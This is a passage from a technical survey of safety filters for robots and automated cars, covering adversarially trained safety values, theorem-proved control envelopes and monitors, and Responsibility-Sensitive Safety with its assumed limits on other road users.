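As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the solution of the discounted equation approaches the true safety value. The algorithm evaluates the current controller against its worst-case opponent, improves the controller, and repeats. With finitely many states and actions, its estimates provably rise steadily to the discounted solution. For continuous systems, neural networks replace the table of values, and the proof no longer applies. In simulated control tasks, the resulting controller never violated its constraints under a learned adversary, while the comparison methods often did.

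Many learned methods scaled to large systems by leaving out the opponent. The largest system in a table from the survey by Ganai and colleagues has 112 state dimensions but no disturbance. None of the listed methods that learn without a system model was applied to a problem with an adversarial disturbance.

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, brought the opponent back by training three neural networks together on simulated games: a critic that estimates the safety value, a controller trained to raise it, and an adversary trained to lower it. Hsu and colleagues also keep a leaderboard of earlier controllers and adversaries, ranked by playing them against each other. This guards against an adversary that learns to beat the latest controller but forgets attacks that worked on others. They tested the method on a simulated car.

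Two networks trained against each other may never converge. *MAGICS* (2024) addresses this with update rules that account for how the critic and the two players depend on one another, and proves that training converges locally. At the point it reaches, no small change to the adversary's network would produce a more harmful attack, but the proof does not rule out a more harmful attack that is very different.

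In *MAGICS* and its predecessors, the disturbance usually stands for forces and model errors, but it can also be another robot. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the algorithm for a game in which one robot tries to score a touchdown against another, with 62 observed quantities and 12 control inputs. Each robot first learns a safety filter, independently of the game's objective, against an opponent that only tries to make it fail, so its fallback controller is trained against far more hostile behavior than it will meet from most opponents.

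### Checking a proposed action

After training, the filter can check a proposed action by using the critic to compute the worst-case value of the next state, min_d V(f(x, u, d)). It blocks the action if this value is negative. The check takes one or a few passes through a network. It would guarantee safety against every disturbance in D if V were exact, but a single overestimate in a learned V can let a fatal action through, and training does not show where the overestimates are.

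*Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues) instead simulates what would happen if the robot took the proposed action and then switched to its fallback controller while the learned adversary attacked. If the robot would lose this simulated game, the filter blocks the action. An error in the critic no longer directly affects the decision, because the filter checks in simulation whether the robot falls.

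They built their filter for a walking robot with 36 state dimensions, using its full dynamics. Earlier filters for legged robots relied on simplified models, which tended to restrict the robots' agility. On two kinds of four-legged robot, with no further training on the real hardware, the filter was more effective than the alternatives they tested when people tugged at the robot or it walked on terrain that the simulator had not modelled. These tests are the best evidence that adversarial training in simulation carries over to physical robots, but they cover only particular pulls and surfaces.

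A simulated game shows only that the fallback controller survives one attack, in one simulator, for as long as the simulation runs. If the learned adversary always pushes the robot from the side, the check does not cover a person pulling on one of the robot's legs.

A more demanding check covers all attacks at once. Hsu and colleagues compute the path that the fallback controller would take after one task action, then surround it with a region containing every state that the allowed disturbances could cause. They permit the action only if this region, widened by the size of the vehicle, touches no obstacle. The learned controller does not have to be trustworthy, because the filter uses only verified paths.

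Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set*, do something similar with convex optimisation problems, which computers solve quickly and reliably. Their path must also end in a set of states from which a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely, because otherwise the check would cover only the path itself. If no safe path follows a proposed action, the robot can continue on the last path that passed the check.

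Such a check gives a proof that covers every disturbance in D, including ones the learned adversary never tried. It requires a model with known error bounds, a correct D and a safe set in which to end. Li and colleagues demonstrated the method on a numerical example. A four-legged robot is much harder to enclose in a tight region because its feet repeatedly make and break contact with the ground, so the strongest guarantees tend to apply to the simplest machines. Detecting in time that a disturbance has exceeded D is a separate problem.

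### Intervening before the last moment

A least-restrictive filter intervenes only at the edge of the winning region, often with the strongest control available. Borquez and colleagues found that this made the blimp's vertical speed jump between its limits. The blimp also cut slightly into obstacles, because the coarse grid and the finite time step delayed the switch until V was already negative. In a similar filter on a small wheeled robot, they raised the switching threshold above zero to allow for this delay.

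The filter can instead limit how fast V may fall. Borquez and colleagues choose the control closest to the learned controller's choice that satisfies

min_d ∇V · f(x, u, d) ≥ −γV(x),

where γ is now a positive constant set by the designer. Far from danger the right-hand side is very negative and hardly restricts anything, and at the edge it is zero. With γ = 4, the blimp passed close to the obstacles without touching them. With γ = 0.75, it stayed safe but took a long, winding route. A function that satisfies a constraint like this, so that some permitted control always exists, is called a control barrier function.

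Oh and colleagues extend this idea to robots that can be simulated but have no available equations. They prove that the exact safety value is a barrier function for every state in the winning region and every disturbance in D. Their filter uses a function Q(x, u, d) in place of V, which gives the safety value after a particular control and disturbance. Among the controls whose lowest Q over all disturbances in D stays above a set fraction of the current V, the filter picks the one closest to the task controller's choice.

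Finding the worst d at every step would be slow, so a neural network estimates it. The adversary from joint training was trained to attack only one controller, and the filter might choose quite different controls. Oh and colleagues therefore trained a new adversary against many controllers saved from several training runs. They prove that if this adversary is locally optimal, the constraint also holds for sufficiently similar adversaries, but they do not prove that the trained network is locally optimal.

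Because an inverted pendulum has only two state variables, Oh and colleagues could compare the learned winning region with one computed on a grid, and the two nearly matched. They also simulated a four-legged robot while an adversary pushed its body with up to 50 newtons, at any point and in any direction. A trial failed if a corner of the body came within 10 centimetres of the ground. In 50 trials, the robot failed in 84 per cent without a filter, in 62 per cent with a least-restrictive filter and in none with the new filter. They attribute the least-restrictive filter's poor result to errors in the learned value, which leave no room for recovery if the filter acts only at the last moment.

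Even with no failures in 50 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6 per cent. The test also favoured the new filter, because the adversary attacking the robot was the same network the filter used to predict attacks.

### Limiting the opponent's total effort

In the HJI inequality, the opponent can keep applying its strongest disturbance indefinitely. This is realistic for a steady wind but not for a person who lunges once. If the designer sets the disturbance bound high enough to cover the lunge, the filter guards against continuous lunging, but with a lower bound the safety guarantee does not cover the lunge.

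*LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) replaces the bound on the opponent's effort at each moment with a budget for its total effort. For each state x, J(x) is the total effort the opponent would need to cause a failure while the robot follows a fixed fallback controller. The filter intervenes when J(x) falls to the chosen budget.

Under the HJI inequality, the robot that retreats at 1 metre per second from a person walking at up to 1.5 had no safe distance. Let effort be the distance the person walks towards the robot. At full speed the person gains half a metre each second, so closing a gap of 1 metre takes two seconds and 3 metres of walking. For a gap of x metres, J(x) = 3x. If nobody will chase the robot for 3 metres or more, a gap of 1 metre is enough.

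So and colleagues prove that a filter that switches to the fallback controller when J falls to the budget prevents every failure the opponent could cause by spending less than the budget. Their proof shows slightly more than the theorem claims. To cause a failure, the opponent has to spend the whole budget after the last moment at which J equalled it, so earlier pushes from which the robot has recovered do not count. The proof requires the exact J, but they learn J by training an adversary to cause failures while spending as little as possible. They state that the guarantees do not automatically carry over to the learned version.

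In simulation, a robot with a top speed of 0.6 metres per second had to cross a crowd of five agents that moved at 0.9 metres per second and sometimes veered towards it. HJI filters trained with a small disturbance bound protected the robot too little, and those trained with a large bound limited its progress. The effort-based filter combined safety and progress better than any of them. Next, So and colleagues had a four-legged robot walk between four waypoints while a small drone repeatedly turned towards it at random moments. In training, the drone had always flown straight. The effort-based filter had the highest safety rate and brought the robot closest to its final waypoint within 30 seconds, followed by the HJI filter.

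### Disturbances without physical units

All these methods need someone to specify the disturbance, such as a force in newtons or a walking speed. Seo and Bajcsy consider a robot arm that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The outcome depends on the egg's mass and the oil on the spatula, neither of which the robot can see. The robot predicts the outcome using a world model, a neural network that learns from camera images how actions change a compressed description of the scene. The numbers in that description have no physical meaning, so no engineer can say how large a disturbance to them would be realistic.

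Seo and Bajcsy's solution is to let the opponent pick any distribution over next states that differs from the model's prediction by less than a fixed amount. The opponent may not pick states unlike those in the training data, because it could then exploit the model's mistakes and make safe actions look dangerous. Seo and Bajcsy choose the limits with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses recorded data to find a set large enough to contain a given share of real outcomes.

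On a real robot arm, a filter trained against this opponent reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 per cent. The calibration indicates only how often the set contains the true outcome, and only in situations like those in the recorded data. It provides little information about a person who starts to behave differently once the robot is in use.

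## Assuming the worst with a machine-checked proof: hybrid games

A learned safety value can be wrong in any state nobody sampled, and a value computed on a grid applies to only one set of brakes, masses and speeds. For some problems, the designer can instead write the winning region as a formula, and a theorem prover can check that the formula is correct for every state and parameter value. A theorem prover is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from fixed rules.

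### Games written as programs

A hybrid program is written in a small programming language and describes a hybrid system, such as a car whose software picks an acceleration several times a second. *Differential Game Logic* (Platzer, 2014) turns these programs into games by dividing the choices between two players, Angel and Demon. For a shield, Demon is the controller and Angel is the environment, which includes all other actors.

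| Notation | Meaning | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| a := −b | Set a to −b | Nobody |
| ?P | The environment loses at once if P is false | Nobody |
| α ; β | Play α, then β | Nobody |
| α ∩ β | Play either α or β | The controller |
| α ∪ β | Play either α or β | The environment |
| α∗ | Repeat α and stop after any round | The environment |
| {x′ = v & P} | Let x change at rate v for a while, with P true throughout | The environment |

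The formula [α]φ means that the controller can play the game α so that φ is true at the end, whatever the environment does. The environment chooses how long each motion lasts and when the repetition stops. If φ is a safety condition, it must hold at every moment, because the environment could otherwise end the game when φ is false.

Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, give an example small enough to solve by eye:

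[(v := 1 ∩ v := −1) ; {x′ = v}] x ≠ 0.

The controller chooses a direction, and then the environment chooses how long x moves in that direction. The controller wins by moving x up if it starts above zero and down if it starts below zero. If x starts at zero, the environment wins by letting no time pass. The game therefore reduces to the formula x ≠ 0, which describes the controller's winning region.

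In a hybrid game, every choice must be assigned to a player. When neither of two robots controls how much time passes, Platzer has the cautious designer assign that choice to the opponent. He calls this kind of contest "analytic competition" because the other robot may not be hostile, and the designer assumes hostility only for the analysis.

Removing losing states round by round always solves a finite game. Platzer proved that in hybrid games, where positions and speeds are real numbers, the removal may still be unfinished after infinitely many rounds. In practice, someone proposes a set of states, called an invariant, and the prover checks that the system starts in the set, that every round starting in the set ends in it, and that every state in the set is safe. Checking an invariant is usually much easier than finding one.

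### A car behind a leader

Take two cars on a straight lane. The follower can brake at b. The leader may accelerate, coast or brake as it likes, but it never brakes harder than B, and neither car reverses. Let g be the gap between them and v_f and v_l their speeds. If both brake as hard as they can, the follower needs v_f²/(2b) to stop and the leader v_l²/(2B), so the follower must keep

g ≥ v_f²/(2b) − v_l²/(2B).

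Define the surplus S = g − v_f²/(2b) + v_l²/(2B), which is the gap that would remain once both cars had stopped. The leader need not brake at once, though. It could speed up, coast for a while and then brake hard. To show that no such plan helps it, let β be the leader's braking at the current moment, negative if it is accelerating, and let the follower brake at b. The three parts of S then change at these rates:

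- g changes at v_l − v_f.
- −v_f²/(2b) changes at v_f, because v_f falls at rate b.
- v_l²/(2B) changes at −v_l β/B.

The surplus changes at a total rate of v_l(1 − β/B), which is never negative because v_l is at least zero and β is at most B. A leader that brakes at B keeps the surplus constant, and gentler braking increases it. The follower can therefore preserve the invariant by braking, without predicting anything.

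A nonnegative surplus S guarantees that the cars stop in the right order, and the condition b ≤ B ensures that they don't collide before they stop. If the gap shrank to zero while S was at least zero, v_l²/(2B) would be at least v_f²/(2b). Since b ≤ B, v_l would then be at least v_f, so the gap could not shrink any further.

Suppose instead that the follower brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the leader at only 4. The follower is driving at 20 metres per second, 1 metre behind a leader driving at 16. Their stopping distances are 25 and 32 metres, so the follower's stopping point is 8 metres behind the leader's. But if both brake fully, the follower would have to close 2 metres before their speeds matched, and it hits the leader after about 0.3 seconds. A designer whose car has better brakes than the leader can avoid this collision by setting b no higher than B in the formula and having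 the fallback controller brake at that rate.

If b is the hardest the follower can brake, the formula is also as permissive as possible. When S is negative and the leader brakes at B, the follower can at best keep S constant. The gap would then equal S once both had stopped, and a negative gap means they collided. The winning region is therefore exactly the set of states where g ≥ 0 and S ≥ 0, and the safety value of the continuous game is the smaller of g and S. This result needs no grid and holds for all b and B with b ≤ B.

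*Adaptive Cruise Control* (Loos, Platzer and Nistor, 2011) gives a machine-supported version of this argument. The following car may always brake, at any rate from b to B, and may do anything else only if the surplus is large enough to last until its next decision. A finite game would grow with each added car, but the paper extends its proof from two cars to a lane with any number of cars, then to a lane that cars join and leave, and finally to a highway with any number of lanes.

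The highway proof assumes, however, that every car runs a verified cruise controller. In each pair, only the front car can accelerate and brake freely, within the limits of its engine and brakes. Human drivers can also cut in from the next lane, which shortens the gap instantly, but the two-car game does not include that move.

### From a proof to a runtime test

The follower's strategy of braking is safe but useless for getting anywhere. A shield needs the full set of safe actions, so the designer writes a control envelope, a formula stating which actions are safe in which states. In a hybrid program, each action gets a test, called a guard:

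(a := −b) ∪ (?enough surplus ; a := A).

The environment now chooses between braking and accelerating. If [α]φ still holds, the car stays safe even when whoever picks among the permitted actions is trying to crash it, so it also stays safe when a learning agent, however badly trained, picks among them.

However, the agent is not a hybrid program and may be a neural network that nobody can verify. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) therefore checks at runtime whether the verified controller could have chosen the same action in the same state. The theorem prover starts from a formula that is true if some run of the model leads from the recorded state to the next one. Before deployment, the prover reduces this formula to plain arithmetic, so the car only has to insert its measurements into an inequality. Any simplification during this reduction may make the test stricter but never looser,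 so the test can raise false alarms but cannot approve an action that the model forbids.

They illustrate this with a water tank that must stay between empty and a maximum level m. The controller sets the net flow f between −1 and 1 litre per second and decides again within T seconds. The resulting test on actions, called a controller monitor, is

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/T,

where x is the current level. With m = 100 litres, a level of 99.5 and one second between decisions, the monitor permits at most half a litre per second.

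The controller monitor rejects a bad action before the tank responds to it, and a fallback controller covered by the proof takes over. Checking the safety condition itself would be simpler, but that check would fail only after the tank had overflowed. Checking the invariant would also be too late, because the proof guarantees a safe action only from states inside the invariant.

ModelPlex also produces a model monitor, which checks whether an observed change is one the model allows. For the tank, the new level must equal the old level plus the flow multiplied by the elapsed time, with some slack for effects the model leaves out. A third test, the prediction monitor, checks whether any deviation up to a fixed size could carry the system out of the invariant before the next decision. Mitsch and Platzer guarantee a safe fallback only if real deviations stay within that size.

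Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, applied these monitors to learning agents and proved that an agent stays safe throughout learning, whatever algorithm it uses, as long as the environment behaves as modelled. The proof resembles the correctness proof for finite shields, with the invariant in place of the winning region. If the current state lies in the invariant and the controller monitor approves the action, the verified program could have taken the same step, and every such step has been proved to end in the invariant. The guards must always allow at least one action, though, or the agent gets stuck.

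Fulton and Platzer tested this approach on a simulated cruise controller trained with Q-learning, a basic algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action in each state. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policies from 12,848 starting states. The shielded policy never crashed, while the unshielded one crashed from 10,492 of the states. Fulton and Platzer write that the shielded agent fell behind the car ahead less often, but their table shows that it fell behind more often, from 12,375 states compared with 2,284 for the unshielded agent. The shielded agent kept a steady distance in only 473 cases, and the unshielded agent in 72. Platzer describes this weakness in *Safe AI for CPS*, a talk on the same work, where he says that verification establishes "what is safe", not "what is useful".

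The experiment also did not test the method against an uncooperative driver. To keep the problem small, the model used only the distance and relative speed of the two cars, and the follower set the relative acceleration directly, so the leader had no moves of its own.

A proof about a hybrid program may not hold for the machine code that runs on a robot. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) closed this gap in *VeriPhy* by generating the executable controller and monitors with proofs at each step. They used three theorem provers, one of them to check the prover that had verified the model, and ran the generated code on ordinary robot hardware.

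### Searching for the envelope automatically

A person still had to come up with the surplus. CESAR, a method by Kabra and colleagues, automates part of that work. The designer supplies the possible actions, the equations of motion and the safety condition, and leaves the invariant and the guards blank for CESAR to fill in.

In their main example, a train at position p must stop before a point e. It travels at speed v, can accelerate at A or brake at b, and decides at least once every T seconds. The best possible invariant is the formula

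I = [((a := A ∩ a := −b) ; motion)∗] p < e,

where "motion" stands for the train's equations of motion over at most T seconds. The guard for each action is then [action ; motion] I, so an action is permitted if the train is certain to be in I at its next decision. Kabra and colleagues prove that no other solution has a larger invariant, and that none with the same invariant permits more actions.

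This formula cannot serve as a shield directly, because evaluating it means solving a game while the train is moving. CESAR therefore restricts the controller until the game becomes easy to solve. If the controller can win with fewer options, it can also win with all of them, so the result is always safe, although it may miss some winning states. For the train, CESAR leaves only the brake. Braking repeatedly is the same as braking once for longer, so the loop disappears and algebra gives

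e − p > v²/(2b).

This is the car-following invariant for a leader that has already stopped. The guard for accelerating follows by asking whether the inequality would still hold after T seconds at full power:

e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b).

The first two terms are the distance the train covers before its next decision, and the last is the braking distance from its new speed. Braking needs no guard. Leaving out acceleration loses nothing, because if braking cannot keep the train safe, no other action can.

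In some problems, the controller has to change its action to stay safe. Kabra and colleagues describe a robot that can only move left or down, at a constant speed V, through a corridor of width 2R with a bend in it. If the robot could use only one action, only the downward branch would be safe. CESAR therefore lets the controller switch actions a limited number of times before settling on one permanently. With one switch, the robot can also start safely in the other branch, provided that VT, the farthest it can travel between decisions, is less than 2R. Otherwise it could miss the opening. A second switch would not make any more starting positions safe. On a circular track where a car may not slow down, no finite number of switches would be enough.

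To prove that an invariant is the largest possible, CESAR tries to show that the environment can win the same game from every state outside the invariant.

Kabra and colleagues tested the method on eight problems. On a laptop, CESAR took 14 to 49 seconds to produce each envelope, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X then confirmed all eight in 8 to 44 seconds each. Six envelopes were optimal, and three of those required the controller to switch actions. The other two were for a parachutist and a robot moving in curves, whose equations of motion have no usable exact solution. CESAR found the envelopes automatically, but Kabra and colleagues tested their optimality by hand.

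The train and corridor examples contain no other driver. The environment only decides when, within T seconds, the controller gets its next turn. The main simplification also requires that repeating an action has no further effect. A leader that can change its braking at every decision violates this condition, because it may respond differently to the follower's second "brake" than to the first. For a game against another driver, the designer may still have to find the invariant by hand, as Loos and colleagues did.

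### What the proof costs

Kabra and colleagues argue that numerical shields scale poorly and lack rigorous guarantees because they divide continuous quantities into intervals. They are right about scaling, but a shield computed on a sound abstraction does have a rigorous guarantee, however coarse the abstraction is. A formula's clearer advantage is that it covers unbounded spaces and leaves parameters open. When a train's brakes wear, the designer enters a smaller b, whereas a grid has to be recomputed or given an extra dimension for b.

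A formula also takes almost no computation to evaluate, but finding it can take a great deal. Quantifier elimination, the algebraic step that turns a game into an inequality, takes time that can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the formula. One of the eight benchmarks was still unfinished after more than 20 minutes, but took 26 seconds once Kabra and colleagues simplified the intermediate results. The successful examples all have a few variables and simple motion. Nobody has written a comparable formula for the previous section's walking robot, which has 36 state dimensions and for which a learned filter was practical.

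A designer can also use a proof to find errors in a numerical method without replacing it. ACAS X, a collision avoidance system developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration, takes its advice to pilots from tables computed on a grid. Platzer and his collaborators proved in KeYmaera X which regions are safe for each piece of advice and compared these regions with the tables. In one encounter, the table's advice was not to climb, although climbing or continuing as before would have avoided the collision.

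No prover can determine what value of B the designer should use. As B grows, the leader's term v_l²/(2B) shrinks towards zero, and the follower must keep its full stopping distance, as if the car in front could stop instantly. With a smaller B, the follower can drive closer, but the theorem no longer covers a leader that hits a stationary lorry.

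## Assuming that others keep within set limits: vehicles and robots among people

The proof has to assume the limit B on the leader's braking and any other limit on what drivers, cyclists and pedestrians may do. Many designers of automated cars accept such assumptions, because a car that had to be safe against every possible manoeuvre by others could never drive on the road.

### Why a car cannot guard against everything

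*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) considers a car in the middle lane of a highway with other cars on all sides. If a neighbour swerves into it, no action can prevent the collision. In a game where neighbours may swerve at will, this position is outside the winning region. Every highway with more than two lanes leads to such positions, and a car could avoid them all only by "staying in the parking lot".

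The three researchers, who worked at the driving technology company Mobileye, based their alternative on tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A careful driver prepares for the car ahead to brake hard, but not for the car alongside to ram him. In the terms of a safety game, the law contains a vague adversary model, which the designer has to state in numbers.

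They also considered showing safety statistically, by driving long enough to measure the accident rate. Human drivers cause about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. If society expects machines to be a thousand times safer, a test would need about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and would have to start again after every change to the software. A simulator doesn't solve the problem, since someone would have to show that its drivers react to the new software as real ones would.

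### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, formalises five common-sense rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on the right of way, be careful where you cannot see, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. RSS constrains only the car's commands, so it can serve as a shield for a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

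The first rule becomes a minimum distance between two cars driving in the same direction:

d = max { 0, v_r ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B) }.

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car accelerates at a rate of at most a, and afterwards it brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most B. This is the surplus condition from the previous section with a response time added. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes.

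When the gap falls below d, the situation is dangerous and the rear car must make what RSS calls a proper response. For ρ seconds it may do anything except accelerate faster than a. It must then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The front car must not brake harder than B, so an automated car with excellent brakes is not always allowed to use them fully when someone is close behind.

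The proof that the rear car never hits the front one is an induction over time. The rear car starts driving only when the gap is safe. When the gap becomes unsafe, it is still just long enough for the proper response to work, so the cars don't touch before the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. The argument then repeats. The only assumptions about the front car are that it brakes no harder than B and does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised the rule in KeYmaera X and proved it safe and optimal for motion along the lane.

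RSS treats sideways motion in the same way: it sets a safe lateral distance and requires a car to stop drifting towards the other car. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the proper response applies to the direction in which they became too close last. Cars driving side by side must therefore stop moving towards each other, while a car that closes in from behind must brake.

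Each car works out its duty towards every neighbour separately and then follows the strictest one. This keeps the computation small, but it works only because the duties never contradict each other. If RSS also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, a car caught between a fast follower and a braking car ahead would have to accelerate and brake at once.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collision occurs if everyone on the road follows the RSS rules. This guarantee is weaker than the one for the following car, which requires only a limit on how hard the car ahead brakes. The car in the middle lane is safe only because its neighbours also follow the rules, much as the robots under one shared shield were safe only because every robot obeyed it. If a neighbour swerves into the car, the neighbour is responsible under RSS, but the passengers can still be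 hurt.

### What the limits cost in metres

If one car follows another, both at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), and the follower can count on braking at 5 metres per second squared, the safe gap depends on how hard the leader is assumed to brake and on the follower's response time.

| Hardest braking assumed of the leader | Gap if the follower reacts instantly | Gap with a one-second response, accelerating at 2 m/s² |
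|---|---|---|
| No limit (it may stop at once) | 40 m | 69.4 m |
| 10 m/s² | 20 m | 49.4 m |
| 8 m/s² | 15 m | 44.4 m |
| 5 m/s² | 0 m | 29.4 m |

If the follower reacts instantly, it needs 40 metres to stop. A leader that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres, so the gap must be at least 15 metres. With the slower response, the follower first covers 21 metres while speeding up to 22 metres per second, and then needs 48.4 metres to stop. That is 69.4 metres in total, and subtracting the leader's 25 gives a minimum gap of 44.4 metres.

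The one-second response adds 29.4 metres to every row, more than the 25 metres that the designer saves by assuming that the leader cannot brake harder than 8. If the follower responds in a tenth of a second, the 44.4-metre gap shrinks to 17.8 metres. Faster reactions are the better way to shorten the gap because they require no trust in anyone else. The zero in the last row depends on that trust. It lets the cars drive bumper to bumper, so they crash if the leader brakes slightly harder than 5.

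### Who chooses the numbers

Nobody in the rear car can know how hard the car ahead can brake, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set B and the other parameters. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as forbidding aggressive driving while permitting assertive driving, and points out that the line between the two depends on what a society accepts. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) similarly describes the parameters as setting a "culturally sensitive balance" between safety and usefulness. Choosing B is therefore partly a matter of estimating how people drive and partly a matter of deciding how much risk to accept.

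In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE published standard 2846, which covers "reasonably foreseeable" behavior, defined in an overview of the draft as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence" (IEEE, 2022). For each of several traffic scenarios, the standard lists which properties of other road users a safety model must assume limits on. When one car follows another, the only such property is the lead car's braking. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the list includes walking speed, how fast the person can turn, and response time.

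The limits describe what people do, which often differs from what the law allows. In one scenario a pedestrian crosses against the signal, and in another a driver may run a red light. A model that assumed everyone obeys the law would therefore not meet the standard.

The standard specifies which quantities need a limit but does not set their values. The overview found only two precedents in regulation at the time. German rules let an automated car assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared, the limit used in the second row of the table. A United Nations regulation on automatic lane keeping counts braking above 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre, but this applies to the automated car's own braking, so it is at best indirect evidence about the vehicle in front.

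IEEE has since added a recommended practice, numbered 3321, for finding and validating the values. A May 2026 amendment to the original standard covers additional scenarios and road users (IEEE, 2026). According to IEEE's working group page, the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and compliance does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

One way to set the limits is to measure how road users behave. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, used almost three hours of drone footage from a university campus in Aachen, with 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. They took the largest value they observed in each scenario as the limit. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking was about 2 metres per second squared.

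Using that number in the RSS formula would be dangerous. With B = 2 and the one-second response from the table, the formula gives a gap of zero. The follower would need about 4.7 metres, because the formula fails when the follower brakes harder than the leader, as in the previous section's example. If a driver brakes at 8 instead of 2, the follower needs 44.4 metres. Three quiet hours on a campus contain no emergency stop, but many must happen on a country's roads every day. A longer recording can raise the largest value in the sample but never lower it, so a limit taken this way depends on the length of the recording.

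Measured limits can also be too high. In the same footage, the fastest acceleration of a crossing pedestrian was 6.45 metres per second squared, more than twice the 3.09 that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues quote for the sprinter Usain Bolt. This was most likely an error in tracking the person from the air. A car that used this figure as its limit would have to allow for any pedestrian suddenly moving into its path.

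### A full-size car against an uncooperative driver

The limits assumed for another car can be purely physical, rather than based on traffic rules or habits. In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020) assumed only that the other car had the same power, steering and friction limits as their own. Within those limits it could do anything, including trying to cause a crash. They solved the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation for the two cars, treating the other driver's actions as the disturbance.

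The assumption of equal limits was needed because a faster pursuer can eventually close any distance, as with the fast walker and the retreating robot. Leung and colleagues call the assumption strong, since real cars have different engines.

The computation used seven state variables, one more than grid methods usually handle, so the grid had to be coarse. It had 10 million points, spaced 2.5 metres apart along the road, and the computation took about 70 hours.

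In the experiment, two cars started side by side and had to swap lanes within a short distance, as cars do when one joins a highway while the other leaves it. One was a full-size test car driving at about 8 metres per second. The other was simulated, and a person steered it with a joystick, sometimes swerving blindly towards the test car. A planner that predicted the human driver's behavior proposed a new path about three times a second, and a separate controller followed that path, updating 100 times a second.

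Leung and colleagues compared three versions of this second controller. The first followed the path and did not react when the other car intruded. The second was a least-restrictive filter that stepped in when the safety value V fell to a small threshold, and it braked heavily and swerved far out of the lane. Near danger, the third used only controls that would not let V fall further, and among these it chose those that kept the car closest to the planned path. It was almost as smooth as the first version and almost as safe as the second, measured by how far and how long V was below zero.

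But in every case V fell below zero, which should be impossible for the last two controllers. In one run it fell from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. That value means the cars would overlap by 30 centimetres if the other driver made the worst possible moves from then on, so the test car avoided a collision only because he did not. Leung and colleagues mainly blame their model of their own car, which allowed the steering to jump to any angle at once, while the real steering needed about two seconds to move from one extreme to the other.

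A larger threshold would not have solved this. The cars had a V of about 0.5 when they started side by side, so a threshold high enough to give the steering time to respond would have prevented the lane swap even with a considerate driver. The model of the other car was also too pessimistic, since it too allowed instant changes of direction. As a result, the human driver could make the test car swerve just by staying in his own lane, slightly towards the shared edge.

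These trials give only limited evidence about real traffic. Leung and colleagues also replaced the virtual opponent with a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car, which the test car tracked with laser sensors at about 4 metres per second, and V again dipped briefly below zero. They conclude that guaranteeing absolute safety on a crowded road may not be realistic, and suggest that a car might then use V to choose the least harmful collision, such as one at a lower speed.

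### Planning around the shield

The violent swerves in these trials are undesirable even when they prevent a crash, and a planner that ignores the shield will keep causing them. *SHARP* (Hu et al., 2021) lets the planner take future interventions into account. The planner estimates what the human driver is likely to do and weighs progress along the route against the risk that an unlikely move will trigger an emergency manoeuvre. When overtaking, for instance, a car might leave extra room or pass more quickly so that a small swerve by the other driver doesn't force it to brake hard.

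Because the shield stays in place, a wrong estimate of the driver's intentions makes the ride less comfortable or slower. In simulations using recorded human trajectories from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, this planner outperformed one that used the same predictions but did not anticipate the shield. However, the recorded drivers could not respond to the automated car, so the comparison covers only part of the interaction.

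### People on foot

A robot on a pavement or in a hospital corridor has a harder problem than a car, because most people can outrun it. The designer can compute everywhere a person could be after a given time and keep the robot out of that area, as roboticists have done with mobile robots. The area soon fills most corridors, since a person who walks at up to 1.8 metres per second can be anywhere within 5.4 metres after three seconds. Leung and colleagues object that this method ignores the robot's ability to react to what the person does and is practical only over short times.

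A designer can keep the time short by requiring only that the robot be standing still before anyone reaches it, rather than that it avoid all contact. The unsafe state is then contact while the robot is moving, and the robot can always win the game by stopping early enough, even against faster people.

Suppose that a robot moves at 1 metre per second, responds within half a second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It stops after 1.5 seconds, having travelled 1 metre. A walking person covers up to 2.7 metres in that time, so the robot must begin to stop when the person is 3.7 metres away. If the robot moves at 0.3 metres per second, 1.6 metres is enough. If someone is within 0.9 metres, the robot must not start moving, because the person could reach it before it responded. A robot that has to pass people at arm's length would therefore be stationary much of the time.

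The distance the robot must keep from people depends heavily on their assumed top speed. The IEEE overview lists maximum speeds from published studies, including 1.8 metres per second for walking, 4 for jogging and 12.4 for running, which is about the top speed of the fastest sprinters. For the robot moving at 1 metre per second, these speeds require distances of 3.7, 7 and 19.6 metres. In a hospital, a designer can almost certainly assume that nobody will reach the highest speed, but a limit at walking speed would not cover a nurse running to an emergency.

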